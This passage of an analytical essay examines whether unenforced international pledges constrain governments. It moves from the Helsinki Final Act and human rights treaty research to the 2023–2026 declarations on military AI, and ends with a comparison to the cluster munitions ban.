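- The issue concerns the group's basic purpose, such as who may belong to it. Quarrels over beef quotas or steel leave much more room for open self-interest.
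- The decision is public enough for others to see who is resisting.
- Someone with a place at the table has reasons of their own to press the point, and a record that opponents can't easily attack.
- Those who claim the benefit of the promise visibly keep their own side of it.
- The government can give way in small steps, with most of the cost falling later.
- Its voters do not punish it for giving way.

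## Human rights commitments: Helsinki and the treaties

Countries that wanted to join the European Union mostly kept their promises while the Union could still turn them away. Human rights pledges seldom come with such a large reward. They concern how a government treats its own citizens, so other governments lose little when it breaks them. Those governments also have no good way to retaliate, since none would respond to torture abroad by torturing people at home. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, contrasts this with trade, where a country can respond to a broken agreement by breaking it too.

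That makes human rights a hard test of the idea that pledges can constrain governments. The test is also well studied, because nearly every government has signed some human rights agreement.

### What the Soviet bloc signed

On 1 August 1975 in Helsinki, the leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The states included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe. They deliberately did not make the Final Act a treaty, and stated in the text that it was not eligible to be registered as one with the United Nations.

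Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in eastern Europe. According to Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, a textbook chapter, East bloc leaders were pleased to get this and in return agreed to recognise a long list of civil, political and other rights. The Helsinki Final Act called frontiers inviolable but let states change them peacefully by agreement, which mattered to West Germany. The seventh of its ten principles committed every signatory to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief. A separate chapter of the Act, which diplomats called the third basket, dealt with matters such as reuniting families and letting people and information cross borders.

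These concessions seemed small at the time. The sixth principle ruled out intervention in other states' internal affairs, and according to a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, most observers assumed that it would prevail if it conflicted with the principle on human rights. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that several Politburo members worried about the humanitarian provisions. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house.

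The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act agreed to three things that made its human rights promise harder to ignore. They agreed to publish the text at home, and did so, according to the Center for History and New Media. They confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. They also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to review how everyone had carried out the Act. Since the conference worked by consensus, no government could later rewrite the text alone.

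### Citizens take up the text

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other Soviet dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence of abuses, such as the mistreatment of political prisoners and refusals to let people emigrate, and sent reports on them to the governments that had signed the Act. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

In January 1977 more than 200 Czechoslovak citizens, among them the playwright Václav Havel, issued Charter 77. It listed rights that their government had endorsed at Helsinki and in two United Nations covenants, which had entered Czechoslovak law the year before, and described how officials violated them. The signatories did not call for a change of regime, but they put the government in an awkward position by asking it to obey documents it had published itself.

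Both governments responded with arrests. Soviet police detained Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Another founder, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years. The philosopher Jan Patočka, a spokesman for Charter 77, died in March 1977 after long interrogations, and Havel went to prison in 1979. By September 1982 the Moscow group had so few members still free that they disbanded it. Seven years after Helsinki, the Act looked like a failure if judged by Soviet conduct.

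The issue survived because people outside the bloc kept raising it. In 1976 members of the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, over objections from the State Department and the White House. At the Belgrade meeting the American delegation criticised the treatment of individual dissidents. The Soviet side called this interference, and the closing document did not mention human rights, but the governments agreed to hold another review in Madrid in 1980. The historian Sarah Snyder (2009) writes in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* that this seemed to secure the conference's long-term future, while the monitoring groups faced a much bleaker future because of repression. Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, in 1978 to support those groups. In 1982 national committees formed an International Helsinki Federation.

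The Madrid meeting lasted until 1983. At the next one, which opened in Vienna in 1986, the Soviet delegation unexpectedly proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments were suspicious, and activists disagreed about whether the offer was a trick or a sign of real change. Since the proposal needed the consent of every participating state, Western governments could demand improvements first, including the release of political prisoners and freer emigration. The meeting ended in January 1989 with an agreement that scheduled the Moscow conference for 1991. By then Orlov and Shcharansky were free and living abroad.

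### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that human rights norms contributed directly to the collapse of communism, because the Helsinki Final Act changed what East and West negotiated about and gave opposition groups a common platform.

Snyder largely agrees but emphasizes the people who used the Act. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) traces how a transnational network of activists influenced governments on both sides. She argues that the network "significantly contributed" to the end of the Cold War, and that historians had underestimated it while concentrating on Soviet economic stagnation, the arms race, ideas, personalities, eastern Europeans' own actions and overextension abroad.

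Bloed (2023), in *Book review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, finds most of Snyder's argument convincing. He credits the Moscow group and Charter 77 with making the third basket work within two or three years. By then, he writes, human rights groups had become what Snyder calls the "36th player" at a conference of 35 states. But he thinks she slightly overestimates their effect on Mikhail Gorbachev's government. Moscow courted Western activists during the Vienna talks partly to win support for its own controversial proposal, so their invitations to Moscow don't prove that they had influenced it. Soviet leaders had also concluded for themselves that the country could not develop without better human rights policies. Bloed helped to found the Netherlands Helsinki Committee, which makes his caution about the movement's influence somewhat more credible.

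*Human Rights as Myth and History* (2015) objects more harshly, treating as myth the idea that a spreading awareness of rights brought down state socialism. Commentators applied that story to the Arab Spring and expected human rights to triumph in Egypt. Instead, the military regained power and its supporters defended the new dictatorship in the name of human rights.

More recent work has studied mid-level diplomats and activists. Pap (2025) reviews one example, a volume that Snyder edited with Nicolas Badalassi. The editors object to histories of the period that focus mainly on statesmen like Henry Kissinger.

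The evidence is strongest for the first steps. Dissidents named their groups after the Act and quoted it, and Western diplomats used the dissidents' information to embarrass Soviet officials. The evidence is much weaker for the last step. Soviet practice did not improve until more than ten years after the signing, once Gorbachev had taken over a failing economy, and the governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989 after it became clear that Soviet troops would not save them. A defender of Thomas can fairly reply that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and that the Act had helped make human rights a condition for that. Still, the Act probably had more influence on who led the opposition and what they asked for than on when the regimes fell.

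### The spiral model

Political scientists' best-known attempt to generalise from cases like this is the spiral model. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set it out in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), drawing on eleven countries including Chile, Kenya, Indonesia, South Africa, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

It has five phases. In the first, a government represses its opponents, who are too weak to resist but manage to get information to activists abroad. When those activists and foreign governments protest, the government enters the second phase, denial. It may dispute the facts, but its main objection is that its treatment of its own citizens is no one else's business.

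If the pressure continues, the government makes tactical concessions. It might release some well-known prisoners, admit a visiting delegation or sign an agreement, usually to recover aid or end its isolation, but it does not intend to change how it rules. In the fourth phase it accepts the norms as valid, ratifies treaties and changes domestic law, though abuses continue. In the last phase it follows the rules out of habit.

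The third phase is the most important in the model. A government that frees ten prisoners because of an international agreement has stopped arguing that the agreement doesn't apply to it. It then has to argue about the facts of each case, which outsiders can check. The concession also gives domestic groups some room to organise, and they form links with groups abroad. Under the rule for breaking a pledge, more monitors raise the chance of exposure and the government's own admissions raise the penalty, so reversing course is riskier than it was before the concession. Risse and his colleagues call this self-entrapment, and it resembles what happened to the governments reluctant to enlarge the European Union.

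A government may not go on to the fourth phase. It can crush domestic groups before they are strong enough, as Soviet police did with the Moscow Helsinki Group. It can also talk fluently about human rights while continuing to jail its critics, as President Ben Ali's government did in Tunisia, one of the eleven cases. In their 2013 sequel, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink gave more attention to the conditions for progress, such as whether a state can control its own police and how much its leaders care about their standing abroad.

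The cases may also be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to study countries where activists ran a visible campaign. According to Hug and Wegmann (2012), findings in this literature tend to depend on the method. Scholars who believe in the power of norms do case studies and find that activists have considerable influence, while scholars who think in terms of incentives run statistical studies and find rather mixed results.

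### Counting treaties

Hathaway carried out one of the first large statistical tests, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. The data covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaty generally had better ratings than those that had not, but some of the worst offenders ratified about as often as the best performers. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had joined the Genocide Convention, as had 47 per cent of those near the worst end of the genocide scale.

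Her figures for torture show what kind of promise governments take seriously. The United Nations Convention against Torture has an optional clause, Article 21, that lets a government allow other member states to file complaints against it. The table covers countries that scored at least 6 on a ten-point scale of democracy, and gives the share that had accepted the convention and the share that had accepted Article 21.

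| Torture rating (1 is least, 5 is most) | Had ratified the Convention (%) | Had accepted Article 21 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 42 |
| 2 | 60 | 33 |
| 3 | 47 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 51 | 2 |

Governments that tortured a great deal were as willing as others to promise not to torture, but almost none of them accepted Article 21 of the Convention against Torture, which allows other governments to complain about violations. Article 21 therefore screened out most of the heavy torturers, which the promise alone did not do.

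Hathaway then tested whether ratification was associated with better conduct than a country's circumstances would predict. She used ordered probit, a type of regression for outcomes that come in ranked grades, and controlled for democracy, wealth, war, population, trade, aid, the country's rating in the previous year and, in most versions, fixed differences between countries. Most treaties showed no significant relationship with conduct. The significant relationships usually linked ratification to worse conduct, but they often depended on how she set up the test. For instance, the relationship was significant for the Genocide Convention only when she adjusted for fixed country differences, and for the Torture Convention only when she did not.

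Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that joined the Genocide Convention, the women's rights convention or a protocol allowing individuals to complain about violations of their civil rights had better records than expected. But full democracies that joined the Torture Convention had worse records than expected, and most of the good results disappeared when Hathaway included countries that were only fairly democratic.

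She suggests that ratifying lets a government get credit for expressing a position, and that if nobody monitors compliance, ratifying can relieve pressure for real reform. She contrasts this with the IMF's Article VIII, where information about compliance is easy to get. She does not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse, and concedes that more abusive governments may be keener to sign, or that signing may draw more scrutiny.

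Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) called the same idea the "paradox of empty promises" in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. They studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999, rating each state's use of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment each year on a scale from rare to systematic. States that had ratified more of six core United Nations treaties tended to have worse records, after allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression. Guatemala, one of their examples, had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. They use the term "radical decoupling" for this widening gap between commitments and practice after ratification.

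The promises may still help. As more governments sign, human rights become a standard that campaigners can use against any of them. States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compare their argument with Thomas's account of Helsinki, in which citizens also used a promise that their governments had meant to be empty.

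Their evidence for this half of the argument is weaker than it looks. They measured the effects of treaties and memberships separately, and did not test whether memberships made the treaties work better. They also counted memberships in international organisations of all kinds, not just human rights groups. Repression makes it harder for citizens to join such organisations, so some of the relationship could reflect repression reducing membership.

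### A standard that moved

Both studies relied on ratings researchers had compiled from the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these reports became stricter over the decades. Monitors looked harder for abuse, gained access to more places and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty at first concentrated on political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously put in a milder category.

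Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people in 1985 and 600 in 2005, and the country ratifies the Torture Convention in between. If monitors learn of 20 per cent of the cases in 1985 and 50 per cent in 2005, the recorded total rises from 200 to 300. Ratification would then seem to have made torture worse, even though torture fell by two fifths.

To correct for this, Fariss combined eight measures based on the annual reports with five based on records of specific events, mostly extreme ones such as genocides and mass killings. Researchers keep revising the event records as new information appears. His model holds the standard of the event records fixed and lets the standard of the reports drift, and it fits the data better than a model with no drift. It also finds no drift in one measure of political imprisonment, the abuse Amnesty had always watched most closely, which suggests that the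 drift it finds elsewhere is real.

On the corrected scores, respect for these rights has improved since about 1980. Countries that have ratified the Torture Convention also have better records, the reverse of the result on the old scores. The new estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.098), but it clearly differs from the old one (p < 0.004). Fariss says this model can't separate constraint from screening. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), he reported a positive relationship between ratifying United Nations human rights treaties more generally and respecting rights.

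Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had already tested whether ratifying a treaty attracts more attention from monitors. They compared State Department reports on a random sample of countries before and after each ratified the Torture Convention, and found no consistent increase in coverage. This test could not show whether monitors had become stricter with every country. One of their other results, though, is slight evidence that Fariss is right. When they allowed for differences between years, which would absorb a worldwide change in standards, the harmful effect of treaties shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant.

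David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that the improvement Fariss found depends heavily on the records of mass killing and on the assumption that the standard for those records stayed constant. Fariss defended his conclusion the following year. The dispute leaves the claim that treaties make governments more repressive weakly supported, but it does not prove that treaties make them less repressive.

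### Courts, campaigners and the middle of the range

An average over all countries may hide an effect in some of them. Beth Simmons made this argument in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), where she examined how a treaty could change domestic politics. Ratification can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise by giving them reason to think their demand is legitimate and might succeed.

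Citizens of stable democracies seldom need a treaty to do these things, and citizens of harsh dictatorships can seldom do them even with one. Simmons therefore expected treaties to have the largest effects in countries between the two, especially those moving towards democracy. She tested this separately for each treaty, using factors such as a country's legal tradition to help separate the effect of ratifying from the reasons for it. Her results broadly matched her expectation. Ratifying the Torture Convention was associated with less torture mainly in countries with some experience of democracy, and ratifying the civil rights covenant was associated with fairer trials in countries in transition. She also found that working courts mattered for rights that people defend through litigation.

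Yonatan Lupu (2013) found that joining the civil rights covenant improved respect for free speech, association, assembly and religion, but not protection from torture or disappearance. Judges can see that a government has banned a newspaper, but they have much more trouble proving what happened in a prison cell, where the government controls the evidence.

*Justice Lost*, a 2007 follow-up by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, found no sign that human rights law reforms the most repressive states, even many years after ratification. K4D's 2021 evidence review, *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, still reported that statistical studies were discouraging, while case studies were more positive but less systematic. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* recommends supplementing existing research with experiments, since nobody can assign treaties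 to countries at random. Experiments can show whether a treaty changes people's opinions, but they can reveal little about whether it changes what the police do.

### New democracies and their successors

If treaties matter most in young democracies, their governments may have a reason to seek strict ones. Andrew Moravcsik examined this in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), a study of the negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950. Governments disagreed most about enforcement, specifically whether individuals could bring complaints against their own state and whether a European court could issue rulings binding on every member.

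The strongest support for compulsory enforcement of human rights law came from recently established or restored democracies such as France and Italy. The less than democratic governments of Greece and Turkey resisted it, but so did Britain and the Scandinavian countries, which is evidence against the view that human rights law spreads from the most committed democracies.

Moravcsik explains this as self-binding. A government that accepts an outside court gives up some control and loses some cases. In return, it gets a court that may restrain whoever governs next. That protection mattered a lot in Italy, which had recently emerged from a dictatorship and had large parties that its government did not trust, but little in Britain, where hardly anyone expected a dictatorship. The supporters got only part of what they wanted, because the final text made both individual complaints and the court's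 jurisdiction optional.

Hathaway looked for the same pattern across eleven treaties and didn't find it. Older democracies ratified more often in five cases, and democracies less than thirty years old did so in four. The other two cases allowed no comparison. Article 21 and the individual complaints protocol are the closest equivalents to what Europeans argued about in 1950, and the older democracies were slightly ahead on both, by 19 per cent to 14 on Article 21 and 39 to 38 on the protocol. These are raw averages that ignore other differences between countries, and ratifying a finished treaty is not the same as fighting for a strong one. But they suggest that Moravcsik's finding may not apply far beyond postwar Europe.

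A government that joins a treaty to bind its successors cannot ensure that they will stay in it. Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them under the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights found that the regime practised torture. In December 1969, facing suspension from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, the regime left the Council and renounced the Convention. The Convention had made repression more embarrassing and left the regime isolated, but the regime stayed in power until 1974.

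### Which features of a promise help

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest attempt so far to find out which treaties work. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations. One of the researchers told Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported enough detail to combine. They covered 53 treaties. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea showed no measurable benefit overall.

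Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties appeared to have their largest effects around signing, much smaller effects at ratification and none when they entered into force, as Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He takes this as a sign that treaties work more through social pressure than through law.

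Faults in individual studies carry over into a synthesis, and any studies that used uncorrected repression scores would have made human rights treaties look less effective than they are. An overall average also can't show whether treaties help in the places where Simmons expected them to. With those reservations, the human rights evidence suggests some conditions under which an unenforced promise might constrain the government that makes it.

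The best-supported condition is a domestic group that can use the text. Charter 77 could show, better than any foreign government, that Czechoslovaks themselves wanted what their leaders had signed. The spiral model and Simmons's argument both depend on such groups. But a promise does not give these groups the freedom they need to stay out of prison.

Independent courts help, especially with violations that leave a public record. *Theory and Evidence Regarding the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* likewise treats domestic political and legal institutions as one of the main reasons treaties work in some countries but not others. Courts did not help the dissidents of the 1970s, because the judges answered to the party.

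The case for repeated review is weaker. The Helsinki meetings kept human rights under discussion in years when the Soviet government would have preferred to drop the subject, yet the 2022 synthesis found no benefit from oversight in general. These findings may be compatible, because much treaty oversight consists of a committee reading a government's report on itself. But at Vienna the reviewers were governments that the Soviet Union wanted better relations with, and they could refuse to hold the conference it had asked for.

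## Declarations between states on military AI

The Helsinki Final Act was a political promise that gained force because citizens quoted it and the Soviet government could not easily cancel the review meetings. Since 2023, governments have endorsed four political promises about military AI. Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The United States wrote the fourth. None is legally binding, and none sets up a review at which a government must answer for its conduct.

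### What the signatories agreed to

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). The resulting Call to Action has 25 points, in which the participants mostly "recognise", "stress", "encourage" and "invite" (REAIM, 2023). The closest they come to a promise about conduct is "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". An army could satisfy this by naming an officer to take the blame for whatever a system does, even if the officer had no real chance to stop it. The participants also invite states to develop national strategies, but set no deadline and ask for no report. RSIS (2023), a research institute in Singapore, called the text "broad and ambiguous" and would have preferred each government to promise a national plan, so that the next summit could check its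 progress.

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit and revised it by November. Steene and Jenks (2023) print the revised text with a commentary in a paper of the same name. Both work for the US military, and Steene helped to develop the Declaration. Its ten measures all begin "States should". For example, senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence systems, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

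The Declaration ends in firmer language. Endorsing states "will" implement the measures and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation", which is more than anyone promised in the Call to Action. But each government decides what information is appropriate. The measure on transparency covers only a state's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks explain that it gives outsiders no right to audit, so a foreign government that suspected a breach could not use it to check.

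The second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action with 20 points (REAIM, 2024). The word "commit" introduces three of them, which promise further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. The strongest wording concerns nuclear weapons. The Blueprint calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in any action critical to a decision to use them. It also reassures militaries that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development.

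The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and its organisers wanted a text about putting the earlier principles into practice. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) recommends some actions that an auditor could check. States should "conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons, "maintain audit trails", and write testing requirements into their procurement rules. They should also tie each system to the specific uses they have tested it for.

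Other paragraphs are much looser. States should "consider" risk assessments before deployment, and should take confidence-building measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". In the opening sentence, the signatories only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the recommendations, including the firm ones. The firmest recommendation adds little for most signatories, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons for legality.

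| Text | Governments endorsing it | United States | China | Firmest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | "Will work to ensure" human responsibility |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No | "Will" implement ten measures |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | "Commit" to dialogue and capacity-building |
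| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | No | No | "Conduct legal reviews" |

### Why support fell

In 2023 the endorsers included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the hosts had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Slightly more states endorsed the Seoul text, 61 by the count of South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but they no longer included China.

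Only 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit in A Coruña signed its declaration on the day. By July, the list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), the declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

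China refused to sign the 2024 Blueprint mainly because of its passage on nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. This is mild evidence that China's leaders thought signing might have consequences, since a government that thought the text had no force could have signed it and changed nothing. But the drafters left nuclear weapons out of the 2026 text and China still did not sign, so the passage can't have been the only obstacle.

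Several delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, published by Dawn, 2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries continue unrestricted.

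If Brekelmans meant "prisoner's dilemma" strictly, the declarations are futile, since each side gains by defecting whatever the others promise. But much of what the declarations contain doesn't create such a dilemma. An army that fields an untested targeting system endangers its own troops, so it has a reason to test whether or not its rivals do. Governments therefore give up little by endorsing testing, and if they later test, that is weak evidence that the endorsement constrained them. The dilemma applies to restrictions that would give a rival an advantage, and the four texts contain hardly any.

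Countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus were divided. Finland, Norway and Ukraine signed, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania do not appear on the Spanish list. Fear of Russia alone therefore does not explain why a government would avoid even soft limits.

### The American reversal

For the United States, the wording of the 2026 text probably mattered less than the change of government. While the Biden administration was recruiting endorsers, the Pentagon's news service described the government as "leading global efforts to build strong norms". Vergun counted 47 endorsers at that point in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. In March 2024 the State Department held a first plenary meeting with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The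 endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, Just Security reports. That October, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. It said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology and over American forces. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the military accepted no limit on AI beyond "any lawful use".

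The Political Declaration has no procedure for withdrawal, but the Trump administration effectively withdrew by letting the meetings lapse. Just Security describes what the summits lost when the United States, their best-known supporter, stepped back, but mentions no consequences for the United States itself. Its partners had more pressing quarrels with Washington at the time, including one over Greenland. If the Biden administration hoped to commit its successors, the Declaration was a very weak way to do that.

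### Looking for changes in practice

There is little evidence that signing these declarations changed how any military behaves. Kahn's *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Just Security and RSIS all review the declarations, and none names a country that changed its doctrine, weapons reviews or procurement because it had signed one.

The Political Declaration drew on existing American policy, so by endorsing it the United States promised to do what its own rules already said. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles in 2020, and NATO had followed with similar ones in 2021. The Declaration then offered much the same content to the rest of the world. Steene and Jenks trace its measure on bias to a Pentagon principle with almost identical wording, and they illustrate its measure on senior oversight with reviews that a Pentagon directive already required.

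Britain's case looks similar. In November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, its Ministry of Defence issued detailed internal rules on dependable AI. They put into effect ethical principles that the ministry had published in 2022, before the first summit. The summits may have sped up the rules, but the rules can be explained without the summits' influence.

The Declaration is more likely to have an effect in countries that had no policy on military AI when they signed. Malawi, which Kahn mentions among the 49 states that had endorsed it by January 2024, may be one of them. A small defence ministry could save a lot of work by copying the Declaration's ten measures. However, outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had done so, because signatories don't have to report on a common form or by a fixed date. Kahn supports the Declaration but says it lacks, among other things, a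 way to measure progress.

A UN vote in 2025 shows how little pressure earlier declarations put on states. Mexico introduced a resolution on the risks of building AI into the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, and all the nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained. The United States had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions at Seoul a year earlier, under a different president. Kahn, who had expected a commitment on the subject to be "an easy win", writes that the American, British and French governments already keep humans in control in practice. Governments can decline to support a resolution because of its drafting or for tactical reasons, so the vote does not show that any of them had changed its mind about human control.

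### The case for declaring anyway

Supporters mostly see the declarations as a way for militaries to exchange information, and judge them by that standard. Kahn calls the Political Declaration a confidence-building measure, the term for Cold War arrangements that helped rivals avoid misreading each other. Examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the advance notice of large troop movements that governments promised in the Helsinki Final Act.

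If a drone's navigation software fails and the drone crosses a border, the neighbouring state may have only a few minutes to decide whether it is under attack. It has some reason to suspect an accident if the two militaries have already told each other how they test such systems and who can shut one down. Unenforceable declarations can work here because both sides want to avoid an unintended war. But the rivals most likely to misread one another are the United States, China and Russia, and none of the four texts includes all three.

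The declarations also cover many military uses of AI besides weapons. Diplomats had spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and by 2023 had not agreed on a definition. Militaries were also adopting AI for intelligence, logistics, recruitment and planning, but had few places to discuss it. The main one, according to Kahn, was the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, which had only 16 participating countries. Steene and Jenks give working definitions for terms such as automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. Negotiators would need a shared vocabulary of this kind before they could write an effective rule, although the vocabulary alone will not restrain anyone.

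REAIM has also led to talks on military AI at the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored General Assembly resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025, and the second set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the recent UN discussions as a new forum. It is open to countries that never came to the REAIM summits, which may matter more now that RSIS finds no sign of a fourth summit.

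### The objections, and the talks in Geneva

Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the Arms Control Association, objected on the day the Political Declaration appeared that a state can endorse the principles, say that it is following them, and then "violate them with impunity" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*, 2023). The Declaration contains no safeguard against this decoupling. The independent commission that advised REAIM recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts, but governments left all three out of the Pathways to Action.

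An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, made a harsher charge, calling the Political Declaration an attempt "to radically undermine" work towards one. Hathaway had a similar suspicion about human rights treaties, that a government can get credit for stating a position and so escape pressure to do more. The United States did oppose a binding treaty, and it offered the Declaration while many other governments were asking for a treaty.

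Treaty talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have moved slowly, as the campaigners feared. The convention has been ratified by 128 countries, and its members decide by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states then proposed opening negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the week-long conference that ended on 21 November did not agree to this, and that governments promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026.

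The declarations probably did not cause this result. Advocacy groups accused Russia above all, but also the United States, of blocking stronger language. Russia was not invited to the first REAIM summit and did not attend the third, and by November 2026 the United States had stopped promoting its own declaration. Both governments wanted to avoid new limits, and in a consensus forum either could have blocked the negotiations even without a softer text to cite.

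### Britain and the cluster munitions ban

Some campaigners would rather leave the consensus forum, as governments did over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Bombs that fail to explode can kill civilians for years afterwards. In 2007, after years of fruitless talks under the same convention, Norway invited willing states to negotiate a ban elsewhere. Britain took part, but it had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq and wanted to keep some. During the final conference in Dublin in May 2008, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, agreed to give them all up. Britain was one of 94 states that signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions that December, and it finished destroying its stockpile in 2013.

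Margarita Petrova argues in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016) that campaigners trapped the British government in its own humanitarian language. Ministers had promised to scrap "dumb" cluster munitions and defended keeping "smart" ones, in particular the M85, whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to go off. Researchers checked this claim against the M85's record in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired it in 2006, and found that about one bomblet in ten had failed. Having objected to weapons that left unexploded bombs behind, the government then had trouble defending the M85. The "enticement" in the title is the credit Britain could earn by helping to lead the ban instead of obstructing it.

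The concession was probably smaller than it looked, because the treaty lets its members fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which protected Britain's operations with the United States. Still, the government destroyed weapons that its armed forces had wanted to keep. No government has made a comparable concession because of the military AI declarations.

Much of the difference lies in what outsiders could check. Clearance teams can count unexploded bomblets in a field, but nobody can count the battlefield decisions in which a human exercised "appropriate" judgement over a machine's recommendation. The M85 also had a stated purpose that it could visibly fail to meet. The closest equivalent in the AI texts is the recommendation in the Pathways to Action that militaries tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. The signatories did not promise to publish those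 uses. If a government did publish them, journalists and campaigners might catch it using a system for something else, and ministers would have to explain the contradiction.

In July 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munitions convention because of the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used the weapons in Ukraine. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025, and Lithuania became the first country to leave. It owned no cluster munitions, so complying had required very little of it until Russia's invasion made the weapons look useful. Its years of compliance were therefore almost no evidence of what it would do under pressure.

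More than a hundred countries remained in the convention, so one exit is weak evidence that the ban is failing. Lithuania also had to hold a vote, state its reasons and wait six months, which gave other governments and campaigners time to object, though they did not change its decision. The legally binding treaty still made leaving slow and visible, whereas the American government dropped the Political Declaration process without any formal step.

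### A state that outgrows its audience

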